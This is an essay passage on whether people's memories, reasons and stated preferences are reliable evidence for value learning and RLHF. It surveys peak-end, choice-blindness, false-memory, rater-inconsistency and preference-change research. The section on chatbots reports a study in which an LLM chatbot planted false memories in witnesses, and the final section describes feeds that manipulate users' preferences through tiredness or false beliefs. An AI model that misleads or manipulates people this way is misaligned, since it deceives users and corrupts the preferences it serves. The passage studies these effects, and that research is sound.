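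Suppose a system learns from these choices, using the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and treating the students as one typical person. It estimates the utility of the longer trial minus that of the shorter one as ln(22 ÷ 10), or about 0.79. Apart from which hand was in the water, the trials differed only in the extra half-minute, so the system infers that this person wants the extra half-minute, nearly as much as the woman in the earlier example wanted salad over pizza. In a replication without the running ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial, which gives an estimate of 0.61. Pooling the two experiments gives ln(46 ÷ 23), or 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.26. More participants would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be positive, so a system that used such data to plan medical procedures would add mild pain to the end of them.

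One reply is that the system is right. People may care how an episode ends, as they do with a holiday or a film, and someone who prefers a bad experience to improve before it stops is not making a mistake. If so, the sum of momentary discomfort is the wrong measure of what he wants, and 0.79 is a fair estimate.

Kahneman and colleagues reject this reading. The students' comments mentioned no advantage in the longer trial that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. On average, the students also rated the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall, but a student who took "overall" to mean "on average" would have been correct, which weakens this evidence. They also tended to say, wrongly, that the longer trial was less cold at its coldest, but this tendency fell just short of statistical significance. The students made all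 of these comparisons after choosing, and people readily justify their choices after the fact. In studies of choice blindness, people even justify choices they never made.

Two experiments would help to show whether students chose the longer trial because they valued a better ending or because their memories misled them. In the first, students would choose after 60 seconds between taking a towel and staying in while the water warmed. Kahneman and colleagues believed that even those who had chosen the longer trial would take the towel, but they did not test this. Staying in would be good evidence that people value a better ending, while taking the towel would be weaker evidence against it, since pain may make students give too much weight to immediate relief. In the second, experimenters would point out, just before the choice, that the longer trial consists of the shorter one plus 30 seconds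 of milder pain. Students who still chose it would probably want the better ending, while those who switched would have been misled by their memories. Of the 32 students, 17 said correctly that the longer trial had lasted longer, but knowing this was not enough to make them switch. They seem not to have used that knowledge when they chose, so I expect many of them would switch if someone drew their attention to it.

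A student might also accept more pain to have a nicer memory. That would be a sensible choice for someone who has to live with the memory for years, but probably few people would make it knowingly. In the survey by Shardlow and colleagues, most adults awaiting treatment refused to accept ten hours of pain they would forget in place of one hour they would remember.

Kahneman and colleagues saw that doctors could face the same problem. Few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a later memory, but patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally choose to repeat the longer one. If a patient will forget the pain, there was a good case for relying on what she wants beforehand. That does not settle the students' case, because they also chose before the trial they expected to repeat, and they needed an accurate view of what they were choosing.

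### Remembering one's own decisions

Asking people what they did may seem safer than asking how it felt. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a filmgoer who has forgotten how bored she was but can infer it from her memory of staring at the ceiling. They argue that remembering their own actions helps people reconstruct the rest of an event, learn from results that arrive long after a decision, and learn about their own abilities and preferences.

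When people use memory to learn about their own preferences, they infer what they like from a record of what they have done, much as an inverse reinforcement learning system does. But they have partly rebuilt that record from their existing picture of themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as an adventurous eater will tend to fill gaps in her memory with adventurous orders, which then seem to confirm that she is one.

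*I would not have done that*, by Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, found that people misremember their own mistakes within minutes. In the first experiment, 300 people searched a grid for hidden black squares while trying to avoid white ones. About two minutes and three more rounds later, they tried to repeat their guesses from the first round, with the black squares now marked and a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. They had touched 13.8 white squares on average but reproduced only 8.6. Most participants suspected that they had left some out, but those who thought they had matched their original number were still about five short.

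Some of this could be ordinary forgetting, since a participant who forgot any of her guesses would touch fewer squares. The second experiment controlled for this: participants had to make one choice on every trial. A hundred people repeatedly chose one of three boxes, only one of which held gems, and then tried to repeat all their choices. They were right 70% of the time when they had found gems and 63% when they had found worthless stones. Choosing at random would have given 33%.

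Under a hidden rule, one of the three positions never held gems. Participants gradually learned to avoid it, but when they reconstructed their choices, they tended to avoid it from the start. The difference from their actual choices was small overall, and it disappeared in a third experiment, in which Sawa and colleagues told people the rule and showed them where the gems had been. The pattern of errors was more robust. When people forgot that they had chosen the gems and picked one of the other two boxes instead, they picked the one in the position that never held gems only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A belief they had formed later was affecting what they remembered doing.

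Sawa and colleagues suggest that people may estimate what they decided in the past by deciding again. This works well if they have not changed, but it hides any change from an observer. Suppose a woman chose salad at four of her first ten dinners with a meal planner, and would now choose it 80% of the time. If she remembers half of those dinners correctly and decides afresh about the rest, she will report about six salads. A planner that relied on her report would underestimate how much her tastes had changed. It would also be wrong to treat the report as independent confirmation of her current choices, since half of it comes from the same tastes. A log of what she ordered would avoid both errors. However, these experiments tested guesses with right answers, and recall of matters of taste may differ.

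Knowing how things turned out can also change what people think they expected. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before. It can involve a distorted memory, a belief that the event was likely all along, or too much faith in one's ability to predict. A diner who falls ill after eating fish may sincerely recall doubts about ordering it that she never had. A system that believed her would infer that she had acted against her own judgement, when she had simply wanted the fish.

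### False memories about food

Researchers can also give people beliefs about events that never happened. In *False beliefs about fattening foods can have healthy consequences*, Bernstein, Laney and colleagues (2005) suggested to 228 people that they had had a bad experience with a fattening food as children, and gave 107 controls no such suggestion. A minority came to believe that strawberry ice cream had once made them ill. According to Scientific American, up to 40% of participants said they were less willing to eat it than before. The technique did not work for chocolate chip cookies. The Psychologist reports that the researchers guessed this was because the students liked cookies more and ate them more often. The study measured what people said they liked and would eat, so it did not show whether they would actually eat less.

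Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, tested whether a false suggestion about childhood affected what people ate. They randomly assigned 120 students to be told that, supposedly according to a computer analysis of their questionnaires, egg salad had made them ill as children. Another 60 were assigned to a control group. Shortly afterwards, during a fake debriefing, a caterer brought in sandwiches with five fillings. Four months later, a different experimenter invited the students to an apparently unrelated taste test, and 153 came.

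After excluding students who might really have had the illness, Geraerts and colleagues classed 41 as believers. Their confidence that they had been ill had risen by an average of 3.3 points on an eight-point scale, but only three of them reported remembering it. Another 58 were classed as nonbelievers because their confidence had not risen. The table shows how many fewer egg-salad sandwiches one group ate than another, expressed as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

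| Comparison | Same day | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Believers ate less than controls | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Nonbelievers ate less than controls | 0.81 | no figure given |
| Believers ate less than nonbelievers | no significant difference | 0.44 |

The groups ate similar amounts of the other sandwiches. On the first day, even the students who rejected the story ate less egg salad, perhaps because the thought of being ill put them off. The suggestion probably caused this drop, since Geraerts and colleagues assigned it at random. The result after four months is less secure because nobody assigned students to believe the story, and those who were already wary of egg salad may have found it easier to accept.

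*The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) combined eight experiments, including those by Geraerts and colleagues, with 1,369 participants in total. About 40% of people who received a suggestion came to believe the event had happened, compared with 8% of controls who received none. Believers differed from everyone else by 0.58 in how much they said they liked the food and by 0.40 in how willing they said they were to eat it. But the randomly assigned suggestion itself accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in liking and had no significant direct effect on willingness to eat. The beliefs were also tentative. In the systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, only one study raised average belief past the middle of the scale.

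Few studies have measured behaviour as well as what people say; Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues counted only two earlier ones. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* describes work in which people who came to believe that spoiled peach yogurt had once made them ill ate less peach yogurt in a taste test the following week. This agrees with the egg-salad result, but findings from two foods are limited evidence.

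If the effect is real, the false memory may change only what a student believes about egg salad, or it may also change how much she enjoys it. In the later taste test, students who believed the false memory also gave the egg-salad sandwiches lower marks for flavour and appearance. In *Healthier Eating Could Be Just a False Memory Away*, Laney, Morris and colleagues (2008) persuaded people that they had loved asparagus as children. Those who believed this liked asparagus more, would pay more for it and rated photographs of it as more appetising. If the food really does taste or look different to them, experienced utility has changed along with remembered utility, and a system that inferred a dislike of egg salad from a student's lunches would be right about what she now enjoys.

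In the pooled analysis, people who only believed the event had happened changed their preferences about as much as those who claimed to remember it. A system could not detect this kind of influence by asking people whether they had a vivid memory.

### Chatbots and edited images

The food experiments needed a questionnaire and an invented computer profile, but a chatbot can make a false suggestion during a conversation. Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024). They showed 200 people a video of a crime, then assigned them to a control group or to one of three groups that were asked five misleading questions by a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot running on a language model. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate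 false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4% of their responses. The number of false memories it produced had not fallen a week later.

Edited images can also create false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs and later showed them either the same photographs, AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos made from the original or edited photographs. Videos made from edited photographs produced the most false memories, 2.05 times as many as the unedited photographs. People who saw these videos were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as people who saw the unedited photographs.

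Neither experiment measured what people wanted afterwards, and misremembering a detail of a stranger's crime is very different from changing one's tastes. But the food studies suggest that even a tentative belief about the past can change what people say they like. A conversational meal planner could plant such a belief by accident. If it asks a woman who has just tried a lamb dish for the first time whether she enjoyed it as much as last time, she may come to believe that she had eaten it before and liked it. If she then ordered it again, her order would look like independent evidence for a preference that the planner had suggested.

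### Whether distorted memory helps the person

A distorted memory can benefit the person who has it. Kahneman and colleagues point out that patients' memories of a treatment can affect their morale and whether they follow medical advice, so a patient who remembers a procedure as mild may do better. Some distortions also protect a person's self-image. Mazor and colleagues describe experiments in which people divided money between themselves and a partner, selectively forgot their selfish decisions, and later overestimated how much they had given away, even when offered a reward for accuracy.

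Chew, Huang and Zhao (2015), in *Motivated False Memory*, argue that flattering memories can partly correct for present bias. Many people have this bias. They give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards, and so put too little effort into things that pay off later. Someone who overestimates her ability expects more from that effort and may therefore work harder.

In an experiment by Chew and colleagues, 701 students took an intelligence test and, months later, looked at six questions with the correct answers shown. Four came from the test and two were new. Students earned a Singapore dollar for correctly recalling how they had done, lost one for a mistake, and received nothing for saying they did not remember. Among those who had answered a question wrongly and claimed to remember their result, between 40% and 65% said they had got it right, while fewer than 9% of those who had answered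 correctly said they had got it wrong. Around 60% claimed to have correctly answered a question they had never seen. Students with a stronger present bias had more of these flattering false memories, a link also reported in the published version of 2020.

These errors don't have to come from a wish to look good, since a student who only wanted to maximise her expected payment would make them too. Students had answered the four original questions correctly about 74% of the time. Someone who recognised a question but had forgotten her answer could expect to gain about 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 dollars by claiming she had answered correctly, and nothing by admitting she had forgotten. The link with present bias is better evidence for the theory, but it is a correlation, and impatient people may just guess more readily.

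Flattering or pleasant memories can also lead to bad decisions. The economists Prati and Saucet cite research in which consumers forgot a product's attributes and filled in good ones, which can keep them buying inferior products. They also describe students who remember their teachers' feedback selectively and then make poor choices about their education. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) models people who are more likely to recall experiences that gave them more utility. Suppose a woman has eaten at a restaurant ten times, and three of the meals were excellent and seven were dull. If she is twice as likely to recall an excellent meal as a dull one, about 46% of the meals she remembers will be excellent, and she may keep going back to a place that usually disappoints her.

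A memory can be useful to a person and still be poor evidence of what she enjoyed or chose. A system has no reason to argue with a woman who remembers being more generous than she was, but if it planned her donations from that memory, it would give away more than she ever did. She might approve, because the memory reflects the person she would like to be, but the system would have to ask her about that separately.

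Some of the distortion may be avoidable. *Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review, notes that motivated memory appears weaker when people know in advance that someone will ask them to recall an event. A meal planner could tell users at dinner that it will ask about the meal next week, or ask them while they are still eating.

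## How well people know what they want

Memory would matter less if a meal planner asked a woman what she would like tonight instead of what she enjoyed last month. She might answer that she wants noodles because she is cold, and that she expects to enjoy them. She can know what she wants without knowing why, and she can know both and still be wrong about whether she will enjoy her dinner.

A system would use each claim differently. To place tonight's order, it only needs to know what she wants. If the noodle shop is closed, it needs to know why she wanted noodles, because she might be happy with soup if she is cold but prefer a sandwich if she is in a hurry. And if she has never tried the noodles, her order depends on her prediction that she will like them, which could be wrong.

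### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. People may not notice what influenced them, may not notice their own response, or may notice both without realising that one caused the other. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general ideas about what usually causes such choices, so an explanation will be right when the usual cause is also the real one. *Telling More Than You Can Know*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, compares people to video game players, who know little about what is going on inside the game.

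In the best-known example, researchers in a shopping mall pretended to run a consumer survey and asked passers-by to judge four pairs of nylon stockings. *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a popular summary, explains that the four pairs were identical. Shoppers still preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) says they cited differences they thought they had seen.

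A system that recorded only which pair of stockings a shopper picked would be right about her choice. But if it also recorded the finer knit as her reason, it would go on to buy her finely knitted stockings, which she may not care for.

The stockings are an unusual case, though. The pairs were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to choose one over another, but when asked for a reason they had to say something. Their answers may still have been true. If a shopper looked at the pairs from left to right and the last one seemed nicest, then "it seemed nicest" correctly describes what happened in her mind. Only someone who had compared many shoppers could see that position made a difference. The experiment shows that people miss some causes of their choices. It is weaker evidence against explanations that cite a clear reason, such as a vegetarian saying she skipped the chicken because it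 was meat.

### Swapped choices

People can also fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for another, and they often go on to defend the option they did not choose. This is called choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they preferred. On some trials the experimenters secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. Wu reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes a similar trick with jam, in which tasters justified preferring a flavour they had not picked.

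People seem to notice more changes to their answers when they care more about the subject. When researchers reversed people's answers to survey questions on moral and political issues, participants noticed only 33% to 50% of the changes, and some defended the opposite of the view they had just given.

A participant who says nothing may still have noticed the swap. She may suspect a mix-up and be too polite to mention it, or feel unsure and let it pass. Wu cites recent measurements of pupil size which suggest that some people register the swap without reporting it. A system that only receives answers would record the false choice either way. But whether participants notice matters a great deal when choice blindness is used as evidence about self-knowledge, because someone who notices the swap and keeps quiet still knows what she wanted.

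Later experiments tested whether accepting a false record changes people's views. According to Wu, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to carry the false preference into later choices, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions. The earlier criticism of experiments on choice, that a choice may simply reveal a liking the first rating did not capture, does not account for these results. A woman who originally chose face A showed a liking for A, so she should have kept choosing A if her preference had not changed.

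Selection bias is harder to rule out. People are probably less likely to notice a swap when their preference was weak, and weak preferences often reverse on their own. An analysis of only the unnoticed swaps would therefore find reversals even if the false record had no effect. A fair test would compare all the swapped trials, noticed or not, with trials without a swap.

### People who rate AI answers

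Wu ran the experiment using the kind of comparison that RLHF depends on. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. On four trials, they then saw the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

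Their explanations suggest that they knew more than this. Language models, with manual checks, sorted the explanations by which response they described.

| What the explanation showed | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The participant said this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| The reasons fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reasons fitted the substituted response | 21% |
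| The reasons were too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Participants clearly accepted the false choice as their own in about a fifth of trials, not in 91%. In one such trial, a participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In another third of trials, people seem to have remembered what they liked about their own choice without noticing that the text was different. Forty percent of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards although they had not objected during the task.

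The set-up also made swaps easy to miss. The page showed only one response, with no label showing whether it had been A or B, and the texts were unfamiliar and did not concern the participants personally. Professional raters often see both responses throughout.

Wu argues that choice blindness threatens the data used in RLHF. In ordinary rating work, however, nobody swaps the responses, and the software records the click before anyone asks for an explanation. The experiment shows only that asking raters to explain their choices would catch few wrong clicks, because a rater who clicked the wrong response by accident might well justify it.

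Wrong clicks matter, and developers could easily overlook them. Wu reversed a random share of the choices in the data used to train two reward models. Reversing about 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger one. Yet with 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversals did far more damage when Wu concentrated them in close calls, the pairs that the model scored most similarly.

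People's answers are also least stable on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but the researchers thought the difference was large enough to exclude slight preferences when they tested their models.

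Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same instability in two existing data sets. In one, they found 683 cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In about 20% of these, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite reply. Another gave ratings of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first person probably had no view to report, while the second may have found the answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

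Wording also affected people's answers. In the second data set, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100, the maximum, and a rephrased version 0.

Averaging over many raters might not remove these errors. The less consistent half of the raters judged the requests 13.2 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Some of this may come from the scale itself, because a rater who puts almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters would therefore tend to have high averages even if inconsistency didn't affect how anyone judged harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open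 whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Even consistent ratings can be misleading. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently while judging a different quality. Repeating the question won't reveal this, so someone has to ask the raters what they thought the word meant.

Asking people what they want can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings work reasonably well when people understand the question in the same way, already have a view, and can give it without the form distorting it. Comparing a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one probably meets those conditions. Language models aren't an easy replacement for human raters either. Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this, but one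 of those nine accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, when it had given its first answer without any reasoning to refer back to.

### How choosing can raise an option's value

Asking someone to choose may also change what she wants. Hornsby and Love describe an experiment that avoids the problem of noisy first ratings. Participants pressed one of two keys to choose blindly between two hidden holiday destinations, and only then learned which one they had "chosen". The choices were really random, so they could not reflect the participants' tastes, yet participants afterwards gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen.

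To explain such results, Hornsby and Love suggest that people do not store a separate value for every option. They have an ideal amount of each attribute, such as sweetness or price, and like an option more the closer it is to that ideal. In their model, the appeal of option i is:

appeal of i = −γ × √(sum over attributes j of wⱼ × (oᵢⱼ − pⱼ)²)

Here oᵢⱼ is how much of attribute j the option has, pⱼ is the person's ideal amount, wⱼ is how much attention she pays to that attribute, and γ sets how strongly appeal affects her choices. The model turns appeal into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. Its new feature is that after each choice, it adjusts her ideal amounts and her attention so that the choice would have been more likely, which leads her to prefer what she picked and similar options.

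Suppose a woman is choosing between two curries. On a scale from 0 to 1, both have a spiciness of 0.2, but one has a sweetness of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Her ideal is 0.5 for both attributes, and she gives each a weight of 0.5. Each curry is therefore √(0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.3 from her ideal, so she has no preference, and she happens to pick the sweet one. Her ideal spiciness stays at 0.5 because the curries are equally spicy. With γ = 1 and Hornsby and Love's learning rate, her ideal sweetness rises from 0.5 to 0.505, and the chance that she picks the sweet curry next time rises from 50% to about 50.1%.

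That change is tiny, but it can build up. Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices from the same starting point, with options that varied slightly around these values. The simulated chooser usually took whichever option was closer to its ideal, so a small early preference for one type tended to grow. It ended up strongly preferring that type and paying most attention to the attribute that set it apart. Chance early in the simulation determined which type it came to prefer.

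An observer using IRL would infer from those choices that the woman strongly likes sweet curry, which would be true by the end, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she had liked it all along. If the meal planner had put sweet curry at the top of the menu on the first night, and she had picked it for that reason, her later orders would reflect a preference that began with the planner's menu.

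Hornsby and Love tested the model's predictions on people. Participants who had just designed a toy robot preferred patterns they had never seen before if the patterns turned out to be on the robot's back. In another experiment, participants chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When the chosen candidate then revealed a position on a subject such as abortion, participants became more likely to agree with it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. A tendency for cat lovers to favour one party would not explain shifts in both directions.

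But the candidate experiment does not establish the details of the model. Participants may have agreed with their candidate out of loyalty, or because they assumed that someone who shared their taste in pets would share their other views. Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. This fits the model, but a shopper who has bought the same coffee ten times running is also more likely to have strongly preferred it from the start.

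### Useful rationalisation

Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people can benefit from explaining their choices to themselves, even if doing so changes what they want. Rationalisation happens when a person acts and then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action reasonable, often going on to adopt them. Cushman argues that this can pass on useful information, because people act from habit, instinct and social norms as well as from reasoning, and these can contain knowledge that reasoning lacks.

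For example, a woman who grew up in a family that never bought fish at the market on Mondays may follow the habit without thinking about it. When a friend asks why, she says that Monday's fish isn't fresh. She had no reason for following the habit, but her answer may well be true, because her family may have started it after a bad meal. Having put the reason into words, she can use it elsewhere, for instance by avoiding fish in restaurants on Mondays. Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction because it treats a habit as if it were a reasoned choice, but can still improve her later reasoning.

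Cushman compares rationalisation to inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who rationalises treats her own behaviour as rational and infers what she must have believed and wanted. This is useful if the behaviour came from a good habit, but if she chose a pair of stockings because of its position on a table, she ends up with a false belief about the stockings. Rationalisation is therefore only as good as the influences it draws on, and an observer who hears her reason cannot tell which kind of influence lies behind it. Her reason is still worth recording, because if she adopts it, it will help predict what she does next.

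### Discovering a value or changing it

When the woman adopts a new account of what she likes, she may be discovering something about herself or becoming slightly different. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell favour the first interpretation. They hold that people have a fallible picture of their own values and update it on evidence, much as they do with other beliefs. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they suggest that this evidence comes from the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust. On this view, someone who says she thought she wanted to be a lawyer, but now sees that it was her parents' idea, is correcting a mistake.

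If reward is evidence, the ordinary rules of evidence should apply to it. Suppose a diner thinks there is a 30% chance that she really dislikes escamoles, the ant larvae mentioned earlier, and an independent 50% chance that she has an automatic aversion to eating insects. Either would be enough to make her feel disgust, and nothing else would. If she feels disgust, the probability that she dislikes escamoles rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%. If she then becomes certain that she has the automatic aversion, the probability returns to 30%, since she would have felt the disgust anyway. She may still feel it, but she has less reason to base her choice of food on it.

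Critics answer that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about her values. They also argue that when a teenager gives up what she once thought was the whole point of life, her values have changed, and she hasn't just discovered values she held all along. People often describe themselves this way, saying that they used to care about something and no longer do.

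A child might think that eating lots of sweets would be wonderful, then eat a whole bag, feel sick and no longer want them. On the discovery view, she had a poor estimate of what she valued, and feeling sick improved it. On the other view, she did value eating lots of sweets, and feeling sick changed that.

The two views seem to predict different things if it turns out that a virus made her ill. If the sickness was evidence, it should stop counting against sweets once she learns about the virus, and she should like them again. If the sickness changed her, she may keep avoiding them even after she learns this. People often keep an aversion to a food that they know did not make them ill. But a defender of discovery can reply that such a person still likes the food but now has an automatic reaction against it, like the diner with the escamoles.

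A better test is whether the order of experiences matters. Two similar children who have the same experiences in a different order should end up wanting roughly the same things if they are discovering values they already have, but early experiences can make a lasting difference if experience changes their values. In Hornsby and Love's simulation, a few early choices determine the outcome, as expected if experience changes values. The experiment with political candidates is also hard to describe as discovery, since a stranger's fondness for cats is not evidence about whether abortion should be legal.

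Many everyday cases can be explained without either view. The child may always have wanted to enjoy herself without feeling sick, but not have known that a whole bag would make her sick. In that case she was wrong about what she would like, not about what she valued. A system could check this by warning her. If she believed the warning and asked for fewer sweets, she had only lacked a fact. If she believed it but still wanted the whole bag, and later disowned that wish, the two views would really disagree about her case.

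Whether her wish for the whole bag was genuine or a mistake would also affect what the system should do. A pill that prevented the sickness would give her everything she wanted if the wish was genuine, but if it was a mistake, the pill would take away the experience that would have corrected it.

Recent evidence on AI companions raises the same question for adults. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to get emotional support from either an AI or a human. When participants could later choose, they were much more likely to pick the kind of partner they had been assigned. In a longer study, people had five-minute conversations with an AI over 28 days. The share who preferred AI for personal conversations rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who preferred humans fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People rated the AI's messages as better than a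 human's only when they had chosen the AI themselves, so those assigned to it became more likely to choose it without finding its messages better. It seems more likely that familiarity changed their preferences than that they discovered they liked talking to an AI, unless they had expected the AI to be much worse than it was.

Some disagreements about what a person values may have no answer. A woman who loves singing finds it pointless while she is ill. She could say that illness distorted her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is well, and nothing she feels later will show which is right. Wentworth and Lorell call values "fictional" in the way that Harry Potter is. People can learn facts about him and get them wrong, even though he doesn't exist. It is a separate question whether people whose values are fictional in this sense have a settled preference for a system to find.

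### Wants as feelings

Others think it makes no sense to call people mistaken about what they want, because a want is a feeling, like hunger or heat, and not a claim that could be false. Suppose someone sees an ice cream shop and wants some. Her friend may be right that ice cream is unhealthy and that the money would do more good elsewhere, but neither point shows that she is wrong about wanting ice cream. She also doesn't have to explain the want for it to count.

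Defenders of this view accept that the beliefs and plans connected to a want can be irrational. A woman makes no error in wanting her partner to wash the dishes sometimes, even if he earns far more per hour than she does. But if she believes that he cannot love her unless he washes them, that belief may be false, and she may lose something she values more by giving him an ultimatum based on it. Defenders also accept that wants change with experience and that some people are out of touch with their feelings.

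Of the three kinds of self-knowledge, this argument supports only knowing what one wants, and only at the moment of wanting it. It doesn't support people's predictions or their explanations of why they want something, and one of its premises is that people often can't give any explanation. A smoker can be certain that he wants a cigarette and right that it will make him feel better for ten minutes, but wrong that he will be glad he smoked it.

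Even the limited claim depends on what a feeling is. In *On Valence*, Carruthers compares two theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. One treats the feeling as a kind of command, such as "more of this!", which cannot be false. The other, which Carruthers defends, holds that the feeling represents something as good or bad for the organism, so it can be wrong. For example, sweets might feel good to a child because sugar was valuable to our ancestors, even though she already has plenty. The feeling would then be wrong about what is good for her biologically, but it could still be an accurate guide to what she wants.

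The defence largely succeeds, but it doesn't help much with value learning. The person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have reported a real feeling each time, but a system would still have no way to decide what to do with the three numbers. A meal planner can rely on what a woman says she wants tonight, but before it plans a month of dinners from her answers, it should repeat some of the questions on another day and let her say that she doesn't mind. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people are allowed to answer "I don't know", which suggests that many had stated a preference only because the form required one.

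## Preferences changed by manipulation

Value learning usually assumes that a person's preferences exist before a system starts to infer them. A system that can change those preferences can also change the standard by which people judge its work. Suppose a news app gives a woman a taste for celebrity gossip over the course of a month. If she then says she wants gossip tonight, her answer may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the app benefited her.

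### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation influences a person through a weakness in her judgement, such as fear, fatigue or a false belief, in a way she would object to if she understood how it worked. Rational persuasion gives her reasons that she can check and reject. Coercion leaves her judgement alone but threatens a penalty for refusing, as when an employer says he will sack her unless she works on Sunday. Education gives her knowledge and skills, which she can later use to disagree with her teacher.

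The part about objecting matters because people sometimes ask for this kind of influence. A runner may set her watch to exaggerate how close her rival is so that she runs faster. The definition also doesn't require intent, because a system that learns by trial and error can find a weakness that nobody told it to look for, and the lack of intent leaves the person no better off. Some philosophers disagree and think that only someone who means to manipulate can do so.

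Some advertisements are rational persuasion and others are manipulation. A poster that truthfully gives the price and ingredients of a soup is rational persuasion. A website with a fake countdown to the end of a sale is manipulation, because it works by rushing shoppers and giving them a false belief, and they would object if they knew. A commercial that shows friends laughing over a fizzy drink is harder to classify. It gives no reason to buy the drink, but most adults know what commercials are for and don't mind. A small child who mistakes the commercial for a cartoon can't guard against its influence in the same way, because the child doesn't know it is meant to sell the drink.

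A parent who serves olives every week to a reluctant child gives no reasons either, and familiarity affects the child whether or not she thinks about it. But the child is tasting the olives, so if she comes to like them, she is responding to the olives themselves. She can also keep refusing them, and few adults resent their parents for doing this. If the parent had instead told her that only babies refuse olives, and shame had led her to like them, that would be manipulation. Since the same preference can arise in either way, the definition can classify only how a preference was produced.

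A feed tuned to hold attention shows each user whatever keeps her watching longest. That may be long documentaries one user is glad to have found, or alarming headlines at midnight for another who is too tired to stop. The feed manipulates the second user if she would object if she learned how it chose those headlines, even though its designers never set out to exploit tiredness. The two users look the same in the company's records because both kept watching.

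### Beliefs, actions and preferences

Influence can change what a person believes, what she does or what she wants. A false headline makes a reader believe a storm is coming, so she opens the weather page. An autoplaying video changes what she does by keeping her watching before she has decided whether to stop. If she comes to look forward to gossip that used to bore her, her preferences have changed.

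An observer who sees only clicks cannot tell whether an influence changed a person's beliefs, actions or preferences, but an experimenter can make progress by removing the influence. If the reader closes the page after learning that there is no storm, only her belief had changed. Only her actions had changed if she stops watching once videos no longer play automatically. A choice that persists after both corrections is better evidence of a new preference. Some cases are mixed. For example, a false memory planted by a chatbot starts as a belief but may later change what the person likes.

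A changed preference can still be the person's own. Everyone's tastes have outside causes, so having an outside cause cannot disqualify a preference. Asking only whether the person approves of the preference now is too lenient, because the influence that produced the preference may also have produced the approval. Asking whether they would have approved beforehand is too strict, because it would rule out ordinary changes in taste, such as when a child who would have objected to ever liking olives grows up to enjoy them.

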